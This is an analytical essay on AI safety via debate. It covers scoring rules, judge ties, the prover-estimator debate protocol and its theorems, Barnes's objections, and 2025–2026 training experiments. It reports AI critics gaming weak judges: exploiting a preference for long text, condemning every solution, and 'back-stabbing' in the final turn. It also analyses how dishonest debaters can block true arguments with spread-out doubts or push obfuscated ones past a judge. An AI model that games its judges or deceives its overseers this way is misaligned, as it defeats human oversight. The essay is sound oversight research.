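Scoring rules also differ in how much they penalize overconfidence. The Brier score, another proper rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. If the true probability is 98%, a forecast of 98% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196 and a forecast of 99.99% has one of 0.0200, so a debater loses very little by claiming near-certainty. The logarithmic score penalizes exaggeration much more, but a debater who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Developers would have to cap the penalty or forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%.

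### Somebody has to find out what was true

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so somebody has to resolve at least some of the claims. The judge's final belief is a poor substitute for a resolved outcome. If the judge will end up 60% confident in a claim and the scoring treats that as the chance that the claim is true, a debater who knows the real chance is 98% scores best by forecasting 60%. If the judge returns to the prior when a debate is unresolved, the best forecast is the prior, and the debaters have no reason to reveal anything they know.

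Researchers who train models with scoring rules therefore need a source of correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training debating agents to state their confidence, with a logarithmic reward based on whether each answer was correct. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a stronger language model to judge subclaims about long reading passages. They then trained a small model on those judgments, using the Brier score, to give each subclaim a probability.

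In their baseline without training, a few debates also appeared to have a perfect Brier score of 0, but only because the model had failed to give a valid probability. Anyone who lets a model abstain has to decide how to score a blank, because if it counts as 0, never answering is the best strategy.

Debaters must also be able to make later answers depend on earlier ones. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater knows that exactly one of two claims, A and B, is true. If the debater gave each a 50% chance, a judge who treated the claims as independent would calculate a 25% chance that both are true. The debater can prevent this by giving B a 0% chance on the assumption that A is true.

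The judge can score the second answer only if A turns out to be true. If A is false, then B is true, and a judge who ignored the condition would give the honest debater the worst possible score for a correct statement. The conditional forecast therefore has to be void when A is false, like a bet on a cancelled football match.

Conditional answers let an honest debater state what it knows about an obfuscated argument, but they don't locate the error. In the logic example with 1,024 leaves, the honest debater gives a randomly chosen leaf a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the honest debater's logarithmic score is only about 0.001 higher on average. The dishonest debater can remove that lead by giving the same probability as the honest one.

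With conditional answers, a dishonest debater eventually can't keep copying the honest one. Once the first 1,022 leaves have turned out to be true, the honest debater gives the next leaf a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, gives the last leaf no chance. A dishonest debater can't repeat these numbers and still maintain that the whole argument holds. But the two debaters' answers differ greatly only near the end of the list, and the judge can score those answers only after checking nearly all of the earlier leaves, which is the work the debate was supposed to avoid.

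### Whether judges use the option to be unsure

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 let judges declare ties, split a reward or state their confidence. None of the experiments described here tests obfuscated arguments, so they show how judges handle more ordinary kinds of doubt.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) let judges declare a tie. They collected questions people disagree on, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved problems such as whether parallel universes exist. Two copies of a language model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or a tie. A tie counted as half a win for each side.

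The models declared ties after a debate much less often than they called a question debatable when answering it directly. This held for almost every model on controversial questions, matters of taste, unsolved problems, moral dilemmas and questions about causes. Changing the debaters barely affected how often a given judge declared a tie. In a related test without a debate, judges scored each side's answer separately and often gave equal scores when both answers were well written. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a judge that declares ties based on good presentation would help a dishonest debater who writes well.

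Other designs reserve the neutral verdict for particular disputes. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) specifies a language-model adjudicator that reads a critique and a rebuttal, then rules the critique valid, the rebuttal valid, or the matter unresolved. The adjudicator holds no belief of its own and doesn't see the debaters' personas. The judge in the July 2026 training study of mathematics debates also had three possible verdicts.

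Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used graded rewards instead in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled the judge eight times and divided the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A four–four split gives each side 0.5, the same as a draw, although no single vote can be a draw.

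Training with a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But the vote share measures how consistently the judge votes, which can differ from how likely the verdict is to be right. A judge with a systematic bias can vote eight to nothing for a wrong answer, and averaging votes doesn't correct an error they all share. In early runs with no word limit on critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text and soon won on almost all problems.

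In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) required judges to rule every proposed answer correct or incorrect, so the judges had full coverage. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with answers that a program could check. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the judge hear only from the model that proposed the answer, and false rejections changed little. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their protocol from the theoretical ones that deal with obfuscated arguments.

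### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

A judge could abstain whenever their confidence is low. They would decide fewer debates, but their accuracy would improve only if their confident verdicts are right more often than their unconfident ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an encouraging result for debate. The Brier score of human judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges started slightly worse than that in both cases, and ended slightly better after a debate but much worse after listening to the single adviser.

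Carro and colleagues also found that people who were highly confident after a debate were right more often. Among the language-model judges in their study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A default that depends on the probability the judge assigns may therefore need to be tested separately on each model.

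Without training, debaters' own confidence is a poor guide. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had models privately bet on their chances of winning. When a model debates a copy of itself, each side's chance has to be 50%, but the models were overconfident. The researchers also had a jury of AI judges decide 60 debates between different models, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of them, and they did not rely on its verdicts for their main findings.

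Confidence is least useful when a debater exploits the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates manipulated to trigger a particular bias. The 86 who reported a confidence of 6 or 7, the highest ratings, were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence also went with 19% higher odds of choosing the side the bias favoured, though the evidence for this trend was weak. Discarding every verdict with a confidence below 6 would have removed about 70% of these verdicts without making the rest reliable.

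## Prover-estimator debate: the prover loses if no error can be shown

Scoring rules can reward a debater for accurate probabilities only if someone finds out which claims were true. Prover-estimator debate reduces that work to one small human judgment per debate. In every round before the last, the reward depends on whether a debater's new probabilities agree with the probability it gave in the previous round.

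Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the protocol in 2025. In July 2026 they revised their paper to correct an error in the main theorem, and they also changed the definition of stability. Earlier summaries, including their own blog post, still give the old definition.

The prover makes the argument, and the estimator says how likely each part of it is to be true. The prover has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, and a dishonest prover who can't do so gets almost no reward. The estimator never has to point to an error, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument in ordinary recursive debate has to guess where the error is.

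### One debate, round by round

The prover starts by answering the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw that neither debater can influence turns this probability into a yes or a no, so an estimate of 70% produces a yes in 70% of debates. The prover receives a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
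2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. Random draws with those probabilities mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then hold.
5. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
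6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, a human judges the one small claim that remains, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument that the human inspects, so the prover can't tailor it to the path the debate took. The game between the prover and the estimator is zero-sum.

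As an example of step 5, suppose the estimator gave a claim a 40% chance and the prover says this is too low. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator's probabilities for those imply a 70% chance for the original claim. The prover gains 0.6 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.4 if it doesn't, so its average gain is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is the difference between the estimator's two probabilities for the claim. If the prover had said "about right", it would have gained nothing.

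These gains are multiplied by a stake that grows each round. The growth factor is ρ (rho), which is also the number that measures the stability of the argument. With three rounds of splitting, the stakes are:

| Stage | Stake if ρ = 4 | Stake if ρ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial answer | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |
| First split | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1/10 |
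| Human judgment | 1 | 1 |

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Both know the main claim is false, as they would in the RSA-2048 debate after running a primality test. The estimator therefore gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true.

The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false. It can also express that exactly one is false, by giving the first a 1/10 chance, the second a 1/9 chance if the first is true, and so on. Once a draw makes one subclaim false, the estimator gives the others no chance of being false. The draws then always produce exactly one false subclaim, so the main claim always fails, as the estimator predicted, and the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

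The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say which way the estimator's 90% is wrong. Nine times in ten the chosen subclaim is true, and 90% was too low by 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and 90% was too high by 0.9. If a human judged the subclaim at this point, a prover who always said "too low" would gain, on average,

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also averages zero by always saying "too high". If the prover instead splits the subclaim into ten in the same way, the estimator gives each new subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.01. After a third split, the estimate for each of the 1,000 leaves is off by 0.001, except at the single false leaf, which the prover can't find either.

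Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a software change with all its logic in one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the change contains bugs without knowing where they are, and its author may not know either. A reviewer in the estimator's role could give that opinion as a probability without finding a bug.

### What soundness promises

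In the ten-subclaim example, every subclaim looked equally suspicious. A real prover could mix obvious truths with doubtful claims and choose where to go next by rules of thumb that the estimator would have to anticipate. The soundness theorem covers any strategy the prover might use. It says that for each one there is an estimator who keeps the prover's average reward below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

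Here d is the number of rounds of splitting, and η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover who always answers correctly can earn up to about 1/256, or 0.0039. One who is right 60% of the time can earn up to about 0.0023, and one who always lies gets at most η. The theorem holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or no one can answer its subclaims, so a dishonest prover can't escape the limit by writing a worse argument.

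The proof relies on the estimator being hard to bet against. Suppose a weather forecaster can't tell which days will be rainy but gives a 30% chance of rain on a set of days, and it rains on 30% of them. Someone with no better information can't make money by betting that the forecasts are too high or too low. Similarly, the estimator needs probabilities that this particular prover can't distinguish, on average, from the true answers. It can produce them without knowing the answers, because they only have to match the answers in ways the prover can detect.

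The proof that such an estimator exists starts with one that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test built from the prover's own strategy separates the estimates from the truth, the estimates are adjusted to pass that test. This is repeated until no such test works, which takes a limited number of adjustments.

Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but not that training would find it. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says that exponential time is probably unavoidable here and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions that would permit a faster method.

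### The estimator's computing bill

The revised proof bounds the size of the estimator by a quantity proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question in bits. At every step of its computation, the estimator may also run the prover. The factor 2^(3q) comes from keeping a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, of which there are 1,024 when q = 10. Each additional subclaim makes the bound more than eight times as large.

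This bound is weak for small arguments. For example, with ten subclaims per split, three rounds, ρ = 4, and a margin η of 1/2,560 (a tenth of the honest reward), the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 for each bit of the question, before any constant factor, even though the whole tree has only 1,000 leaves.

A deeper tree doesn't necessarily save computation. Another round multiplies the number of leaves by ten, but it cuts the honest reward to a quarter, so η has to shrink with it and the bound grows by a factor of at least 16. The bound guarantees a saving over writing out a very deep tree only if each split has more than ρ² subclaims. The protocol still saves human effort, because the human judges only one leaf. A cleverer estimator might need much less computation than the bound allows, and AISI asks researchers either to remove one of the bound's factors or to show that the bound is tight.

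The estimator also has to know whatever the prover knows. In the ten-subclaim example, a prover who had planted the error in the seventh subclaim could pick that one, call the estimator's 90% too high, and gain 0.9 times the stake when the human found it false. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked about this problem, Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. He added that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model, because it could then find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

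### How far a small doubt can spread

A protocol that never rewarded the prover would also be sound, but a useful one has to reward honest provers, and that requires stable arguments.

Suppose the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε. An argument has stability parameter ρ if the resulting probability of its conclusion is wrong by at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion's probability.

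A conjunction of ten claims is true only if all ten are true, and it has a parameter of 10. If all ten are true but the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion can end up with a 10% chance of being false. This happens when each scenario the estimator considers has at most one false claim.

In the paper's contrasting example, about drug studies, the parameter is 4, so the same 1% doubts can move the conclusion by at most 4%. One way to get that number, with details invented here, is to have twelve studies and a conclusion that survives unless at least three of them are wrong. The doubts about the twelve studies add up to 12%, and defeating the conclusion takes three errors, so the conclusion can move by at most 12 × 1% / 3 = 4%. The paper presents stability as a natural requirement in fields where evidence is uncertain. Scientists who combine many studies already test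 their conclusions by dropping one study at a time and checking how much the result changes.

The 2025 definition was much stricter because it required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion, which corresponds to a parameter below 1. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who is 90% sure of each subclaim should be, say, 95% sure of the conclusion. A majority vote among three studies behaves this way if their errors are independent. If each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

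But an estimator trying to defeat a true claim can say that the studies fail in pairs. If each of the three possible pairs has a 5% chance of failing together, each study still has only a 10% chance of failing, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time. The revised definition allows for every such combination, which gives this vote a parameter of 1.5. It also makes the parameter at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, since the estimator can always put all its doubt into a single scenario in which everything needed fails at once.

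### Why an honest prover gets paid

The completeness theorem makes two assumptions about the decomposition the honest prover uses. It must have a parameter of at most ρ at every split, and the prover must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. If each assumption fails for at most a share γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions the honest prover can expect to earn at least

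1 / ρ^(d+1)

This holds against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. The prover calls the estimator's probability too low whenever the current claim is true and too high whenever it is false, then moves to the subclaim where the estimator's probability is furthest from the truth.

A lying estimator can delay being caught, but its lie shrinks more slowly than the stakes grow. Suppose ρ = 4, d = 3, the main claim is true, and the estimator gives it a 0% chance. The prover loses the initial reward of 1/256. To stay consistent in the first round, the estimator has to be wrong by at least 25% about some subclaim, and the prover moves the debate to that subclaim. The estimator then has to be wrong by at least 6.25% somewhere in the second round and by at least 1/64 (about 1.6%) in the third.

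A human then confirms that the last claim is true, and the prover receives 1/64 at full stake, four times what it would have received if the estimator had told the truth from the start. If the estimator stops lying earlier, the prover instead receives the reward for inconsistency in that round, and its total reward is at least as high.

The two theorems together describe what training should produce if it works, which is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy knowing that the other will respond as well as possible. Suppose that 1% of questions lack a stable decomposition, another 1% have subclaims the prover can't answer, ρ = 4 and d = 3. If the margin η and the players' distance from the equilibrium are both 1/25,600, the revised proof limits the prover's wrong answers to about 5% of questions.

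To approach such an equilibrium, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times between prover updates during training, so the prover learns from debates in which the estimator has already adapted to its current strategy.

Small rewards make this training slow. If the total reward in a debate has a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), distinguishing an average of 1/256 from zero by two standard errors takes about 2,600 debates. For the conjunctions of ten, where honesty is guaranteed a reward of only 1/10,000, it takes about four million.

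### True claims that cannot earn the reward

Someone has to set the growth factor before training, and so decide how unstable an argument may be. Suppose they choose 4, and an honest prover then defends a true claim by splitting each claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. The estimator gives the original claim a 0% chance of being true and stays consistent by doubting each subclaim by 10% at the first level, 1% at the second and 0.1% at the third. When the human confirms the last claim, the prover scores 1/1,000, less than the 1/256 that a stable argument would have scored. The estimator therefore wins without identifying any error in a true argument.

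Raising the growth factor to 10 restores the guarantee for these conjunctions but lowers the guaranteed reward for every argument to 1/10,000. The estimator's margin has to shrink in proportion, which increases the computing bound about 1,500-fold. Even then, the protocol does no better than ordinary recursive debate with an opponent who picks subclaims at random, which would find the one false leaf among 1,000 in one debate out of 1,000. Prover-estimator debate improves on random search only when an argument's parameter is well below its number of subclaims.

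The prover also cannot fix an unstable argument just by adding more arguments. Suppose three separate proofs each establish a conclusion. That split is very stable, with a parameter of 1, because the conclusion fails only if all three proofs fail. But if each proof needs ten steps, the next split has a parameter of 10, and the guarantee has to cover the worst split on the path. AISI expects most real computations to include at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might first define what a vague question means and then offer plenty of evidence. A mistake in the definition would ruin everything after it.

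The authors describe rejecting true claims with unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety. Accepting those arguments would let a dishonest prover win with a false claim, while rejecting them loses only some true answers. For claims that have only unstable arguments, they suggest formal proofs, because a debater can present a whole proof as one dependable subclaim once a computer has checked every step.

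The theorems are about averages. If 5% of the questions in training have only unstable arguments, the prover's average reward drops slightly, but the average doesn't show which questions are affected. AISI says that where no perfect answer exists, the current theorems guarantee nothing and "the debate could output anything". It proposes looking for a weaker guarantee that the prover would at least give its honest best guess.

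### Barnes's objections

In a comment on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes said she was really impressed by the technical work. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims down recursively, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading because it implies that the method avoids obfuscation. Irving agreed with her comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

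Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked her to elaborate. Perhaps she already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, though he thought the result would still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Or perhaps she thought the paper's proof that efficient estimators exist was too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The original challenge was to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. No one had disputed that a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

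I think she is right about those examples. The honest physics arguments were long and often needed near-certainty at every leaf, as unstable arguments do. But besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol can reward an honest prover for a stable argument far too large for the human to read, and the estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover without solving the hard subclaims.

Barnes thought obfuscation might rarely be a problem, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. She thought the human debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that learned to translate a language without supervision might translate it well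 but have no compact argument for a particular translation.

Alternatively, a protocol might recognize when debaters would know which branch contains a flaw if there were one. They would know this for the proof behind the primality test but not for the search for a factor, which also differs in length. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, even if a full explanation for a layperson would be long and unstable. Such a protocol would accept some large, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

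Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that there is a tradeoff between the two. She said that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals who is dishonest. She read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including ordinary proofs. The 2026 definition allows such arguments, but their guaranteed reward falls so quickly with length that her objection still largely applies.

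Irving added that the prover must be able to answer its own subclaims. Without this requirement, one could rewrite any problem in a mathematical form that spreads each answer over many redundant values. This would always produce plenty of independent evidence, and therefore stability, but the prover would not know whether the new subclaims were true.

The 2025 paper constructed arguments that were stable, as the paper defines it, by combining independent evidence through majority votes, much as John von Neumann had built reliable machines from unreliable parts. Someone then has to know that the evidence is independent. AISI warns that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. Human judges also tend to share biases, so adding more judges doesn't necessarily help.

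To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but not the judge. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

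Shared human biases also threaten the last step of the protocol, which treats the human's verdict as the truth. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it can steer the debate to one that the judge will get wrong. The estimator then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or, if it predicts the judge's mistake, for contradicting its earlier estimates. Irving called this a big issue and pointed out that it would also affect a judge who had time to examine the entire tree, so a better debate protocol can remove only some of the risk.

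### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete implementation with trained language models. They started both roles from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later tried 3 billion and 8 billion. The debates covered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark whose passages are often several thousand words long. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

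The estimator was updated after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. Neither learned anything useful. The estimator's accuracy on subclaims fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%, although it had access to the passage. A prover that can't break a claim into sensible subclaims can't exploit a mistaken probability, and an estimator learns little from subclaims unrelated to the question.

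Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale, because the theory's incentives did not turn into something the models could learn by ordinary training. I don't think the experiment supports this. The main setup ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, so the prover received no more than 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

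The experiment also didn't test whether the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation, and they didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They also calculated rewards from the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, whereas the protocol's rewards depend mainly on inconsistencies between rounds, with a verdict only at the end. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the revised theorem, so they could not have used the theorem's stakes. The result does show that setting up the roles and rewards isn't enough to get the intended behaviour from small models.

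Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for further work. Researchers would first make sure the verdicts on the smallest claims are reliable, then check that the prover's subclaims relate to the original claim, and then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would test deep trees with hidden flaws only after joint training was stable.

Other debate experiments from 2026 use different protocols. *Research update: RL on Debate Games* trained much larger models of 30 billion parameters, and the accuracy of their proposed solutions rose during training, but those debates did not use recursion or assign probabilities to subclaims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also tested ordinary debate and found that it beat hearing from a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* notes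 that there is still little work on debate as a training reward.

Barnes and Irving discussed what a convincing experiment would look like. Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and wanted datasets designed to provoke them. Barnes wanted to test whether well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. Experiments that look only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow, and an obfuscated argument is unlikely to appear.

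## How false objections can block true arguments

A dishonest critic can respond to a long, true argument the same way an honest critic would respond to an obfuscated one. It can agree that every step looks plausible and assign each step a small chance of being wrong, without identifying a specific error.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, and the critic gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If the judge treats the doubts as independent, the whole argument has a 0.99^100 chance of holding, or about 37%, and a judge who accepts anything above 50% rejects it. If the debate then moves to one step and the judge finds it true, a logarithmic score gives the critic ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and gives 0 to a debater who said 100%. The critic scores only about 0.01 less than that debater, even though its doubts lowered the probability of the conclusion by 63 percentage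 points.

If the critic had instead given the conclusion a 37% chance, and someone had then established that it was true, the critic would have lost 1.005, exactly 100 times the penalty for doubting one step. Spreading the doubt across the steps doesn't reduce the total penalty, but the judge checks only one step in a hundred, so the critic loses only a hundredth of that total.

With n steps, a critic who wants to bring the conclusion down to a probability P gives each step P^(1/n) and loses −ln(P)/n when the judge checks one. To bring a true argument down to 50%, the critic needs these doubts:

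| Steps in the argument | Chance the critic gives each step | Cost when the judge checks one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 93.3% | 0.069 |
| 30 | 97.7% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 0.0007 |

The critic loses fewer points for this attack as the argument gets longer. If the winner of the verdict also gets +1 and the loser −1, a penalty of 0.01 is worth accepting whenever the doubts raise the critic's chance of winning by more than half a percentage point.

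The judge doesn't have to treat the doubts as independent, but the critic's numbers don't show how to combine them. If each of a hundred steps is 99% likely to be true, the argument has a 99% chance of holding when the steps are either all true or all false, but no chance when exactly one must be false. A critic can claim that one step must be false, but a dishonest critic can claim this as easily as an honest one, so the judge needs evidence beyond these probabilities to tell them apart.

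### Honest arguments with a 4% disagreement

The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew in 2020 suggest that real arguments are vulnerable to this attack. They had around 30 nodes when less than half expanded, so a complete tree would have more than 60. If every claim splits in two, about half of those nodes are leaves. The largest disagreement in the trees was 96% against roughly 100%. A critic who disagreed by that much on 30 independent leaves would lower the conclusion's probability to 29% and lose only 0.04 when the judge checked one leaf. The tree for the three-icebergs problem was even longer, with more than 20 nodes before a second branch reached a leaf.

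A gap of four points is also very hard for a judge to rule on. Suppose the honest debater gives a true leaf 99.99% and the critic gives it 96%. A judge who doesn't know the answer can compare the scores each debater should expect, given the judge's own confidence q that the leaf is true. The honest debater comes out ahead if

q × ln(0.9999/0.96) + (1 − q) × ln(0.0001/0.04) > 0

which requires q to be above 99.3%. A judge who is 99% sure that the leaf is true therefore still rules for the critic. This fits the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano said judges often needed. They report no trial of the attack on actual judges.

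### How the attack uses each rule

The rule the OpenAI team used in 2019 completely prevents false objections from blocking true arguments, because it counts an argument as correct until someone finds a flaw in it. Obfuscated arguments also win under this rule, because no one can find their flaws. Every rule that penalizes unverifiable arguments gives the critic some way to block true ones with false objections.

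A critic who raises a checkability objection says that nobody can check 100 steps, which may well be true. Requiring the critic to stake something on the objection deters false objections only if the judge dismisses them more often than valid ones. The honest debater's best protection is outside evidence that someone would have found an error, as in the RSA-2048 debate.

If the longer argument carries the burden of proof, the critic can win by raising doubts that stay unresolved, without persuading the judge of anything. Each time the honest debater defends a step, the defence adds more steps for the critic to doubt. Requiring both sides to write out their arguments in full limits this attack, because the critic then has to point to an error in a text that both sides can search. However, some true arguments are too long to write out.

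If the judge defaults to uncertainty, the critic gets the reward for an unresolved debate. That reward is a full win if the default is to reject the claim, and even a draw is better than the loss the critic could otherwise expect. Where a more demanding check exists, applying it to some unresolved debates limits this advantage.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can spread doubt over subclaims as part of its normal role. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, the estimator can consistently give each step a 99% probability and the conclusion 0%. Only a stable argument limits how much such small doubts can affect the conclusion. Li and colleagues' protocol also protects robust arguments, but under it a critic can defeat a true 100-step chain by truthfully showing how sensitive the chain is to errors.

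### Critics that learned to condemn everything

Guan and Hou tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, but the models learned little. The best evidence on what critics learn therefore comes from ordinary debates, which have no rule about unverifiable arguments.

The July 2026 research update on reinforcement learning in debate games reports that a crude version of the attack emerged during training. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the two-turn protocol, a proposer gives a solution and a critic argues against it. The four-turn protocol adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic, so the critic speaks last in both.

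They ran the experiment with two judges. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the debaters, and the other was the same Qwen model as the debaters. For comparison, they also trained a proposer without a critic in two ways, rewarding it either for convincing the judge or for getting the answer right.

The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both debate protocols ended with higher accuracy than convincing the judge alone and lower accuracy than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, the runs were not clearly separated, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training.

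Meanwhile, in the four-turn runs with Llama, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or short of a full proof. In the four-turn protocol, the critic learned to say first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers call this a back-stab.

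Calling a solution incomplete resembles a checkability objection because it faults the argument without identifying a false step. But these solutions were short, and a proposer with one more turn could have answered many of the complaints. The study shows that a critic can learn to block true arguments even when they are checkable, but it doesn't measure how much worse the problem would be with arguments that nobody can check.

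The researchers acknowledge that their plots show a single random seed. They also say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer-only comparison. They had not tested the effect of a note about seeking the truth in the debaters' prompts, and they had no comparison with a critic that stays fixed. They were unsure whether the judge's three possible verdicts had the right meanings for the task, and thought that changing them might lead the judge to reject fewer correct solutions.

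### Why accuracy rose anyway

A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions, because training in the July study compares each solution with other attempts at the same question. The proposer makes eight attempts, and the training method subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and that half of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.06. On average, a correct solution earns 0.04 more than that and a wrong one 0.04 less, so training still favours correct solutions even though the judge rejects 90% of them. If the judge rejected everything, all eight rewards would be equal and the proposer would learn nothing.

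A high rate of false rejections is therefore tolerable in training if all true answers are rejected at about the same rate. The spread-out attack mostly causes rejections of true answers with long arguments. If the judge accepts 5% of long, correct solutions and 10% of short, wrong ones, training pushes the proposer towards the wrong ones. Competition problems seldom force a choice between a long, correct solution and a short, wrong one, so rising accuracy on MATH is weak evidence that false objections would be harmless elsewhere.

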